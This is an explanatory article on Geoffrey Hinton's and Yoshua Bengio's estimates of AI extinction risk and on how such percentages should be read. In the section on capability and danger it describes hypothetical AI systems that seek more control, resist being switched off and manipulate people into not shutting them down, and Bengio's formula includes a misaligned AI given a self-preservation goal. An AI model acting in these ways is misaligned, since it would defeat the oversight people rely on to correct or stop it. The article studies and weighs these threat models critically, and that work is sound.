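# Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's Estimates of AI Extinction Risk Since 2023

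## Who the two scientists are and what a risk percentage states

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples, underlies nearly all of today's artificial intelligence. In 2023 both began to warn publicly that AI could end humanity. Hinton's best-known estimate of the risk is 10 to 20 percent; Bengio gave 20 percent in July 2023. People who follow the subject informally call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Comparing percentages from two people, or from one person in different years, is difficult because speakers attach them to different events, periods and assumptions, often without saying so.

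### The two scientists

Hinton, a British-Canadian born in 1947, took up neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts those strengths until the outputs are right. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Hinton credits Rumelhart with the basic idea. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet. Google bought their company for $44 million the next year, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto until he resigned from Google in May 2023, aged 75.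 Well over a year after his warnings began, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave him and John Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible.

Bengio, a Canadian born in Paris in 1964, has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993. He founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and was its scientific director until 2025. He and his colleagues introduced a language model in which a network learns to represent each word as a list of numbers, so that what it learns about one word carries over to similar words. In 2014, with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho, he published a translation system built on "attention", which lets a network weigh how much each part of a text matters for the next word it produces. Today's chatbots depend on attention. In November 2025 he became the first AI researcher with more than a million citations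 on Google Scholar.

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the advances that made deep (many-layered) neural networks central to the field (ACM, 2019). LeCun, who was at Facebook when the award was announced, does not share the other two's alarm about AI.

The warnings drew attention partly because the prize had recognized both men as builders of the technology that they said might kill everyone. Hinton had also left a senior post so that he could speak freely, and O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, pointed out that Bengio was the only one of the three prizewinners who had never taken a job with a tech giant. Both men said they had recently changed their minds. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by the spring of 2023 he no longer thought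 so.

None of this makes either man a proven forecaster, and critics objected at once. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and other present harms to worry about something farther off. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind chatbots) and headed a company in which Hinton had invested, called talk of an extinction-level event unproductive. Bengio told the same reporter that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. He thought the main difference was that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and he himself was more of an optimist.

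### Two public texts without a number

In the spring of 2023, the two men responded differently to a pair of public appeals. The earlier one, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. Bengio, whose name heads the institute's list of prominent signatories, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he explained that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year before.

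Hinton did not sign the letter calling for a pause. He told CNN that this was because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*). According to Fortune (2023), he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in an interview where he also said he was among those who consider AI an existential risk, and a close one. He objected to the remedy, so his refusal is not evidence that he thought the danger smaller than Bengio did.

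On 30 May both men signed the other text, a single sentence of 22 words, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives in full. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are the first two signatories listed under the center's *Statement on AI Risk*. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people had signed by the day of release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not LeCun. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the sentence was kept short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it. It therefore gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and someone who put the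 risk at 1 percent could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50 percent.

### What a percentage leaves open

Estimates of the size of the danger therefore have to come from individuals. These estimates are called p(doom), a term that seems to go back to a comment the programmer Tim Tyler left in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. It remained insiders' shorthand until the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 brought it into newspapers. Critics have complained ever since that it is too vague to measure anything. The complaint is partly fair, but a speaker can remove most of the vagueness by stating a few things along with the number.

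A risk percentage depends partly on which event it covers. "Doom" may mean the death of every human, an AI takeover after which people might live on without any say in their future, or a "catastrophe" of no stated size. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 percent. The choice of event matters even more in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of a panel of AI experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a threshold still well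 short of extinction, the median was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly.

Another is the horizon, the period that a probability covers. A longer horizon cannot lower the probability, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the same experts gave the tenth-of-humanity catastrophe a probability of 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. So 10 percent within ten years is a much graver forecast than 10 percent within thirty, though the two look identical in a headline. Many speakers name no horizon, so listeners cannot tell whether they mean the coming decade or the rest of history.

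Risk estimates also depend on their conditions. Some people assume that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, will exist, and estimate only what would follow. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50 percent on that condition in October 2026. Others include the chance that nobody builds it, which lowers their figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median for 2100 was 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one, and the medians for 2030 were 0.08 percent and 1 percent. Some people also warn about what would happen if nobody acts, while others make forecasts that allow for laws, research and luck.

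Finally, a risk percentage can be either an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate. An independent impression is the probability a person reaches from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think. An all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to other informed people's views. *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this distinction and notes that Gregory Lewis drew the same one between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". A colleague's argument can properly change a person's independent impression if the person finds it good, but the mere fact that the colleague holds a belief should affect only the all-things-considered estimate.

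Both kinds of estimate are honest. The all-things-considered estimate, which takes account of other people's views, is usually better for making decisions because it guards against one's own blind spots. It is worse for finding out what experts think, because averaging many such estimates counts the same opinions several times. In 2024 Hinton gave a figure above 50 percent as his own and 10 to 20 percent after taking account of others' views. Bengio supposed that Hinton was the more pessimistic of the two, but only the first of Hinton's figures is higher than Bengio's 20 percent.

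Suppose a researcher named Marta thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, there is a 50 percent chance that it permanently takes power from humanity. She puts the chance that someone builds it within 30 years at 30 percent, expects any takeover to follow quickly, and sees no other route to one. Her probability of an AI takeover within 30 years is therefore 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. She also thinks a takeover would have a one in three chance of killing everyone, so her probability of human extinction through AI within 30 years is 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05. Marta could truthfully give her p(doom) as 50, 15 or 5 percent, depending on which of these probabilities she means.

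Suppose Marta gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Her probability of a takeover in that time is then 0.10 × 0.50, which is again 5 percent, so if she says only "5 percent", she could mean either of two different things. Suppose also that colleagues whose judgment she trusts as much as her own put the chance of a takeover within 30 years at 5 percent, and she averages their estimate with hers. Her estimate falls from 15 percent to 10 percent, although her own reasoning about the risk hasn't changed. A speaker who repeats an old percentage for a shorter period has become more worried, even though the number is the same.

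### What AI researchers said in 2023

People usually compare such figures with an October 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading venues. A randomly chosen group of 655 estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, within the next 100 years. The median was 5 percent, meaning that at least half the group answered 5 percent or less, but a minority with high estimates raised the mean to 14.4 percent. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent includes the mean and is above the median, so whether he seems typical or alarmed depends on which statistic is quoted.

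The survey results also suggest that these numbers should not be read too precisely. Grace and colleagues gave other random groups slightly different wordings of the question. Without the 100-year limit, the mean rose only to 16.2 percent and the median stayed at 5 percent. Either the respondents expected nearly all the danger to fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit. A third wording covered only disaster caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is one kind of AI disaster, so it cannot be more likely than AI disaster in general, yet the group that saw this wording gave higher figures, with a mean of 19.4 percent and a median of 10 percent. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. Between the two surveys, the year by which researchers saw a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their probabilities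 of extinction or disempowerment hardly changed.

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited to the survey took part, and many suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5 percent, as everyone else. This is strong evidence that worried respondents did not inflate the median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very high answers can shift. The respondents may still be poor forecasters, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a subject often predict it badly.

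These are opinions from 2023. Grace ran a further wave in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon". In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its comparison for a survey of people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, attendees gave a mean of 50.5 percent to a question adapted from the 2023 one. According to the paper, the gap likely reflects who chose to attend, the altered wording, the use of bands instead of free figures for answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

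## Hinton in 2023: from "not inconceivable" to one in ten

### What Hinton believed before 2023

For most of his career, Hinton saw little to fear in his own field, because neural networks were weak and he expected progress to be slow. Rothman (2023) writes in the New Yorker profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that Hinton thought his research might take a century to bear fruit. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he liked that its world-destroying AI was a neural network, because the film made the technology look promising.

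He also believed that the brain learned better than any computer. For about 50 years he assumed that artificial networks would improve as researchers made them more like real ones. He considered language models powerful but still "inferior" to people, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. In another interview he remembered his estimate as 20 to 50 years for "general purpose AI". Both are recollections from the spring of 2023, after he had changed his mind, so they give only a rough idea of his earlier view.

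His last project at Google came from this faith in the brain. In ordinary AI, a computer stores the strength of each connection, called a weight, as a number. Hinton wanted chips that would hold the weights in their physical structure, as a brain does, an idea he called "mortal computing". Such a machine might run a large language model on about 30 watts instead of megawatts. Nobody could copy what it had learned into another machine, so each one "would have to go to school", as he told Rothman, and its knowledge would be lost with it.

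The chips needed a learning method that brain-like hardware could carry out, and Hinton could not find one that was good enough. According to his account, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI* (McAleese, 2024), his methods worked in small networks, but backpropagation on digital computers did much better in larger ones. Then it occurred to him that "it might not be my fault" and that the digital systems might simply be better. He dates this conclusion to the beginning of 2023. It is more credible as a change of mind because it went against his taste, since he found backpropagation "so unsatisfying intellectually", but it is still an inference from one researcher's failure to find an alternative.

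### "Not inconceivable"

CBS published an interview with Hinton on 25 March 2023, when he was still at Google. The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked what the chances were "of AI just wiping out humanity", and whether anyone could put a number on it. Hinton answered "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent" and laughed, then added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

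Taken literally, "not inconceivable" rules out only a probability of zero. News articles repeated the phrase without the rest of the exchange, which appears in full in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. Hinton had just been talking about Vladimir Putin, who he thought would use autonomous weapons "right away" if he had them. He added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it did not wipe out humanity, but that the political system "needs everybody to be sensible". The post tentatively concluded that Hinton worried more about malicious users than about well-meaning developers losing control of what they build. It also suggested that Hinton's private probability might lie below 1 percent or above 10 percent, and that he might not have wanted to state it on the record. Both readings were fair at the time, but the one about malicious users was soon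 out of date.

He was more definite about timing. He now thought general-purpose AI might arrive in "20 years or less". When Silva-Braga asked whether five years was a silly suggestion, Hinton said he would not completely rule it out, although a few years earlier he would have said "no way". His earlier forecasts had erred in both directions. He had underestimated the pace of AI in general, but in 2016 he predicted that computers would read medical images much better than doctors by 2021. In May 2024 he admitted that this was wrong and said it would take another five to ten years.

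### Leaving Google

Hinton left Google partly to warn the world about AI, the reason news reports gave when his departure became public on 1 May 2023. "I left for several reasons," he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson a year later, according to a machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). One reason was that he was 75 and had decided to retire at that age anyway. Another was to speak freely about the dangers. He had become "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the start of 2023, and around March he began talking to other people who feared it, including Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. They encouraged him to go public.

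Hinton did not leave Google in protest. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reports his tweet that Google had acted responsibly. According to TechPowerUp, he also told the BBC that he had "some good things" to say about the company and that they would be more credible if he did not work there. His job was part-time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He therefore gave up less than the popular story implies, and his resignation is weaker evidence of his alarm than his own words are.

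Hinton's statements about regret were not always consistent. In May he told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. By November, when Rothman's profile appeared, he was saying he had no regrets, and he had answered one journalist's question on the subject with a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien".

### "A passing phase"

Two days after the New York Times interview appeared, Hinton said at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference, that it was "quite conceivable" that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He argued that biological intelligence had to come first because digital intelligence needs someone to build it. Once it exists, he said, digital intelligence can absorb everything people have written and then learn from direct experience of the world. It might keep people around for a time to run the power stations,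 "but after that, maybe not" (Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

"Quite conceivable" sounds more serious than "not inconceivable", though neither phrase can be turned into a percentage. The kind of danger Hinton described had changed more clearly since March. He still mentioned bad actors who would build robot soldiers, but his "big worry" was now that someone would give AI systems the ability to set their own goals.

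He offered no remedy. He said that stopping development might be rational but thought it unrealistic, partly because the technology had good uses in medicine. His one hope was that even rivals such as the United States and China might cooperate to prevent a takeover, as they could over nuclear weapons, because it would be bad for everybody. In the same week he called AI a bigger threat than climate change, adding that "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). He later told Rothman that people know what a solution to climate change looks like, which is to stop burning carbon or find an effective way to take carbon dioxide out of the air, but that he knew of nothing comparable for AI.

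### "My guess is that they will take over"

Hinton went further in a lecture at the University of Toronto on 27 October 2023 (Sorensen 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*). "My guess is that they will take over," he said of AI systems, because they would be "much, much more intelligent than people ever were". He called this "my best guess" and said he hoped he was wrong. The lecture is easy to misdate because the university published its report in November 2023 and again, with a recording, in February 2024.

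People normally call something their best guess when they think it more likely than the alternatives. If Hinton was speaking carefully, he had moved in seven months from refusing to give a probability to implying a high one. But he named no date, and he was talking about a takeover, which need not kill everyone. Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the university, raised that possibility in the discussion afterwards. She wondered whether advanced AI systems might find people interesting enough to side with them, since a less intelligent person can still be a good conversational partner if they have some knowledge, or a way of looking at a problem, that the other lacks.

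Three days before the lecture, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had called on companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Bengio had become alarmed over the same months. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes him as writing that his "apprehension steadily grew" as language models improved.

### The first figure

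Hinton's first traceable number comes from Valuetainment, a media company, which reported in early 2024 that he gave a 10 percent chance to AI exterminating humankind within 30 years. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, adds a condition, describing his estimate as the "chance of extinction in the next 30 years if unregulated". Because both reports are secondhand, the figure is less well supported than the remarks above, which come from recorded interviews and talks.

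Hinton's 10 percent estimate covers only extinction, and only within 30 years. The 5 percent median in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 also covered permanent disempowerment, and the survey question covered 100 years. The gap between Hinton and the typical researcher is therefore wider than the difference between 10 and 5 percent. But the condition "if unregulated" limits his estimate to a world without effective rules, so someone who expected governments to regulate AI well could accept it and still think extinction much less likely than 10 percent.

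One way to compare estimates with different horizons is to convert each to a constant annual risk. For 10 percent over 30 years, the yearly chance of survival is the thirtieth root of 0.90, or about 0.9965, so the annual risk is about 0.35 percent. Over a century, that would add up to about 30 percent, roughly twice the survey's mean of 14.4 percent. Nobody, including Hinton, thinks the risk is the same every year. It should be low before very capable systems exist and higher afterwards.

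### Why digital systems might learn better than brains

Hinton's case for expecting machines to surpass people starts from a difference in hardware. Each brain is wired differently, so its weights are useful only in that brain. "If the brain dies, the knowledge dies," he told Rothman. The weights of a digital network are numbers in a file, so if a computer breaks, its owner can load the file on another one and get exactly the same network back. Hinton therefore calls such systems immortal.

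Because the weights are numbers, many identical copies of a network can also learn at once. Each copy processes a different part of the training data and calculates a gradient, a list that shows, for every weight, how quickly the error would rise if that weight increased. The copies then average their gradients, and all of them make the same adjustment:

new weight = old weight − (small step size × average gradient)

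For example, one weight might be 0.500 in all three copies, with a step size of 0.001. The first copy has processed French novels and calculates a gradient of 20. The second has processed computer code and gets 40, and the third has processed medical papers and gets −30. The average is 10, so every copy lowers the weight by 0.01, to 0.490. The copy that processed only French novels has now learned a little from code and medicine. The copies update every other weight in the network the same way, and repeat this until together they have processed a large share of the internet.

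People have no equivalent. Hinton told Thompson that when he produces sentences, his listener has to work out how to change the connections in their own brain so that they might have said the same thing. McAleese estimates the speeds at a few bytes per second for human language and gigabytes per second for digital copies, a ratio of about a billion. Hinton spoke of copies sharing "trillions of bits", which is about what one would expect from a single exchange of gradients in a network with a trillion weights.

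This is the strongest part of his case because it describes how companies already train their models. Hinton said at EmTech, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," but this was true of training, not everyday use. As Rothman notes, developers at the time trained a model once and then released it, whereas a brain keeps learning.

The next step is more speculative. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while GPT-4, in Hinton's comparison, has about 1 trillion. Yet he estimates that such a model knows a thousand or even several thousand times as much as any one person. With a hundredth of the connections and a thousand times the knowledge, it would hold about 100,000 times as much per connection. Hinton takes this as a sign that backpropagation may be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses.

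The gap has other explanations. Hinton accepts that it comes partly from how much more the models read. He has also said that the brain evolved mainly for vision and for controlling movement, so most of its connections presumably have little to do with storing facts. And a count of facts measures only one kind of learning. LeCun pointed out to Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars had taken hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training. Measured by the experience needed to learn, the brain was far ahead in 2023. The evidence supports the claim that backpropagation can store a great deal of knowledge in few connections, but it does not settle which method is better overall.

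Digital learning also uses a lot of energy. A brain runs on 20 to 30 watts, while training a large model takes megawatts, about 50,000 times as much by McAleese's figures. Hinton had begun his mortal-computing project to avoid this energy use, but he came to think that the extra power gives digital systems an advantage no brain can have.

His argument also depends on the models understanding what they have absorbed, which many critics doubted, calling them glorified autocomplete. Hinton replied that to predict the next word really well, a system has to understand what has been said. He tried examples that he thought a model could not simply have looked up. He gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which the rooms of a house are blue, white or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years' time. It advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow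 ones alone. He also asked ChatGPT to explain a joke of his, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and it connected the stray space to the drug OxyContin. These anecdotes could not have settled the argument in 2023, but they show what he was reacting to.

### From capability to danger

A machine could outdo people at every mental task and still do only what they asked. To argue that AI could cause extinction, Hinton must also explain why a very capable system would act against human interests. His explanation concerns subgoals, which are goals a system adopts because they help it achieve another goal.

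His example is a program that plans holidays. Its user asks for a holiday and does not want to manage every detail, so the program has to set itself subgoals, such as getting the traveller there and finding a hotel. Companies will build systems that can do this because they are more useful. But some subgoals help with nearly everything, and one of them, Hinton told Rothman, is to "get more control". A system with more money, computing power or access can finish more of its tasks. It also cannot finish a task after someone has turned it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The system can arrive at these subgoals just by working out what would help, without a survival instinct or any dislike of people.

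Hinton said at EmTech that a model could learn to manipulate people from Machiavelli and all the novels ever written, and that even if it couldn't pull levers itself, it could get people to pull them. In October he predicted that AI would learn to manipulate people so that they did not switch it off (Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*). He has since added that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. His example is a baby's influence over its mother, which evolved for that purpose. He also fears that AI systems able to copy themselves would compete, and that those that took the most resources would spread at the expense of less aggressive ones.

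LeCun told Rothman that he was not scared. The desire to dominate "has nothing to do with intelligence", he said; "it has to do with testosterone". Hinton's argument does not depend on any such desire, so this does not answer it. Rothman thought of the spiders that had covered Hinton's windows with webs, expanding their territory without wanting to dominate anything. LeCun also expects it to be "relatively easy" to design AI systems whose objectives match human ones, which is more relevant to Hinton's argument. A system whose objectives included staying under human authority would have a reason not to take control, but Hinton thinks nobody knows how to make sure a system has such objectives.

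The subgoal argument also doesn't show that an AI with a reason to seek more control has a reason to seek all of it. Most control is harmless. A holiday planner that asks for a password or a larger budget, for example, is seeking control in Hinton's sense. To seize control from humanity, it would have to be able to succeed, and the gain would have to outweigh the effort and the risk that people catch it and shut it down. Hinton himself has said of this danger that "at present it's all just theorizing", which is why he wants companies to run experiments on how systems might escape control while those systems are still less intelligent than people.

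The idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek power predates 2023, and AI safety researchers already called it instrumental convergence. Hinton had mainly changed his view of AI's capabilities. When Thompson asked him why his discovery about digital learning had frightened him, he answered, without mentioning subgoals, that machines would become more intelligent than people "sooner than I thought" and that they were "just a better form of intelligence".

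Nearly all of his numbers likewise describe capability. Digital copies share information a billion times faster than people do, but we can't infer from this how likely they are to kill anyone. The missing quantities are the chance that a system's search for control leads to a takeover, the chance that people fail to prevent it, and the chance that a takeover ends in extinction.

By 2024, according to McAleese, Hinton put the chance that AI would surpass human intelligence within 20 years at 50 percent. The chance within 30 years must be at least as high. If extinction through AI requires such machines, then his 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years implies a chance of at most 20 percent (0.10 ÷ 0.50) if the machines arrive in that period. Yet his best guess in Toronto was that AI would take over. The two statements are compatible if he expected most takeovers to come after those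 30 years or to leave people alive, but he did not say which. When he later gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, a shorter horizon than before, he warned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings" (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*).

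## Bengio in 2023: a 20 percent estimate and the steps behind it

Bengio gave his 20 percent estimate in July 2023, along with three component estimates that multiply to roughly that figure. A month earlier, he had published a formula that lets readers enter their own estimates. Hinton showed no calculation for his 10 percent, so Bengio's figure is easier to check and criticize.

### How Bengio changed his mind

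Bengio knew the argument that AI might escape human control years before it worried him. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from the autumn of 2023, he recalled supervising a master's student, David Krueger, who was already very concerned about it, though Bengio paid little attention. In 2019 he read *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a very capable machine could threaten humanity if its goals differ from ours. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay dated 12 August, Bengio (2023) recalls that he followed the reasoning but still thought AI research was good for science and society. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

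When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was noticeably better at what he calls "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He also took the progress seriously because of his own research. For over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might give them the reasoning they still lacked, so he could picture how someone would add it.

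In 2023, Bengio expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years. He has described his earlier forecast as 20 to 100 years, "decades to centuries", and, on The New Yorker Radio Hour, maybe 50 years. He attached 95 percent confidence to the new range in June and 90 percent in August. That change doubles the chance that the true date lies outside the range, but he did not remark on it, so the confidence levels were probably round numbers rather than calculated ones.

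A shorter forecast alarmed Bengio because he already accepted that nobody knew how to make such a system safe. In the autumn interview, he summed up this reasoning as "One plus one equals two". He later also worried that even if researchers found a safe method, somebody could use the same knowledge to build an unsafe machine.

On 31 May 2023 a BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, repeated the BBC's quotation, "You could say I feel lost," for Fortune. Bengio denies having said this to anyone. He says he told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around bringing something good to society. Only a full recording could settle the dispute, but it has some bearing on his credibility. The headline suggests that his distress had overtaken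 his judgment. In his own account, his forecast changed first and the distress followed. If emotion had distorted his thinking, it had done so earlier, by making it comfortable to ignore the risks, though he does not claim to be free of bias now.

Bengio's distress was real. In late August he told TIME that the experience was like learning "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He also said that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Two people changing their minds separately is better evidence than one persuading the other, though both men were reacting to the same few products. But by the time Bengio gave his 20 percent estimate in July, his reasons were no longer independent of Hinton's. By 22 May Hinton had commented on a draft of an essay by Bengio, and in August Bengio credited Hinton's argument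 that digital systems gain an advantage from sharing what they learn.

### "Around, like, 20 per cent"

In mid-July 2023 the Australian broadcaster ABC published an article about p(doom) in which Bengio said, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also quotes him as saying that he had been asking people for weeks to convince him not to worry, and that nobody had succeeded.

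ABC reported three estimates behind the figure. Bengio gave a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. He gave a more than 50 percent chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. And he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that humanity could hold off such attacks, which leaves a 50 percent chance that it could not. If "more than 50 percent" means only slightly more, the total is

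0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent.

The total comes to 20 percent only if the chance that someone or something turns the technology against humanity is 80 percent (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20). "More than 50 percent" could mean 80 percent, but it could also mean anything up to 100 percent, so the reported estimates fit any total from just over 12.5 percent to 25 percent. "I got" suggests that Bengio had calculated the figure, and "around, like" suggests that he had rounded it. His 20 percent is not meaningfully different from 15 or 25 percent.

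Bengio's 50 percent estimate for human-level AI within a decade is consistent with his range of 5 to 20 years. Ten years is twice the lower end and half the upper end, so it is a natural place for even odds. He had asked other AI researchers similar questions, and their answers suggested to him that the missing pieces might well be found within ten years. He did not say whether the 20 percent was his independent impression or had moved toward their views.

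The word "catastrophic" is vaguer still. In his writing that summer, Bengio counted as catastrophic both the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to human rights and democracy. In the autumn he told Obsolete that extinction was "a, hopefully, unlikely event" at the far end of a spectrum. He preferred to speak of loss of control, because people could lose control of an AI that did not go on to destroy them. He compared losing control of an AI to an animal escaping, which may do little harm if the animal is weak and a great deal if it is powerful. If he meant the same thing by "catastrophic" when he spoke to ABC, his probability of extinction was at most 20 percent and could have been much lower. The 20 percent would also include outcomes that are not existential catastrophes, such as a collapse of democracy from which people later recover.

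Bengio's 20 percent is double Hinton's first figure, but it does not show that he was twice as worried, because the two estimates covered different events and periods. Hinton's 10 percent was for extinction alone, over 30 years, in a world without effective regulation. Bengio's event was much broader, and his decade was the period in which human-level AI might arrive, so the harm could come later. If all of his 20 percent did fall within those ten years, the annual risk would be about 2.2 percent, about six times the 0.35 percent that Hinton's figure implies.

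### Four propositions and a formula

Bengio had set out a more careful version of the same reasoning three weeks earlier, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), dated 24 June. It takes the form of a dialogue between someone who sees no reason to worry about very powerful AI and someone who does. Before the dialogue starts, he asks readers not to guess at the probability of catastrophe directly. They should first estimate the probabilities of four better-defined statements, each of which assumes that society makes no relevant change to its structure or regulations:

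- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
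- D: even if A comes true, and then B or C, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

By "superhuman" he means that the AI outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, though not necessarily on every one. If P<sub>A</sub> is the probability of A, and so on, the risk of catastrophe is approximately

P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

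The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio multiplies the chance that nobody gives a catastrophic order by the chance that nobody releases a misaligned system. This gives the chance of avoiding both, which he subtracts from 1.

The estimates in ABC's article roughly match these parts: the arrival of the technology, its use against humanity by people or by AI, and the failure of defences. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the chance of at least one of B and C is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.1875, or 18.75 percent, which Bengio might well have rounded to "around, like, 20". This is a guess at how he reached his figure, since ABC did not report separate estimates for B and C, and the match is imperfect because A also requires the AI to be cheap. The calculation would explain why he said "more than 50 percent"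 for the danger from AI or people together but 50 percent everywhere else.

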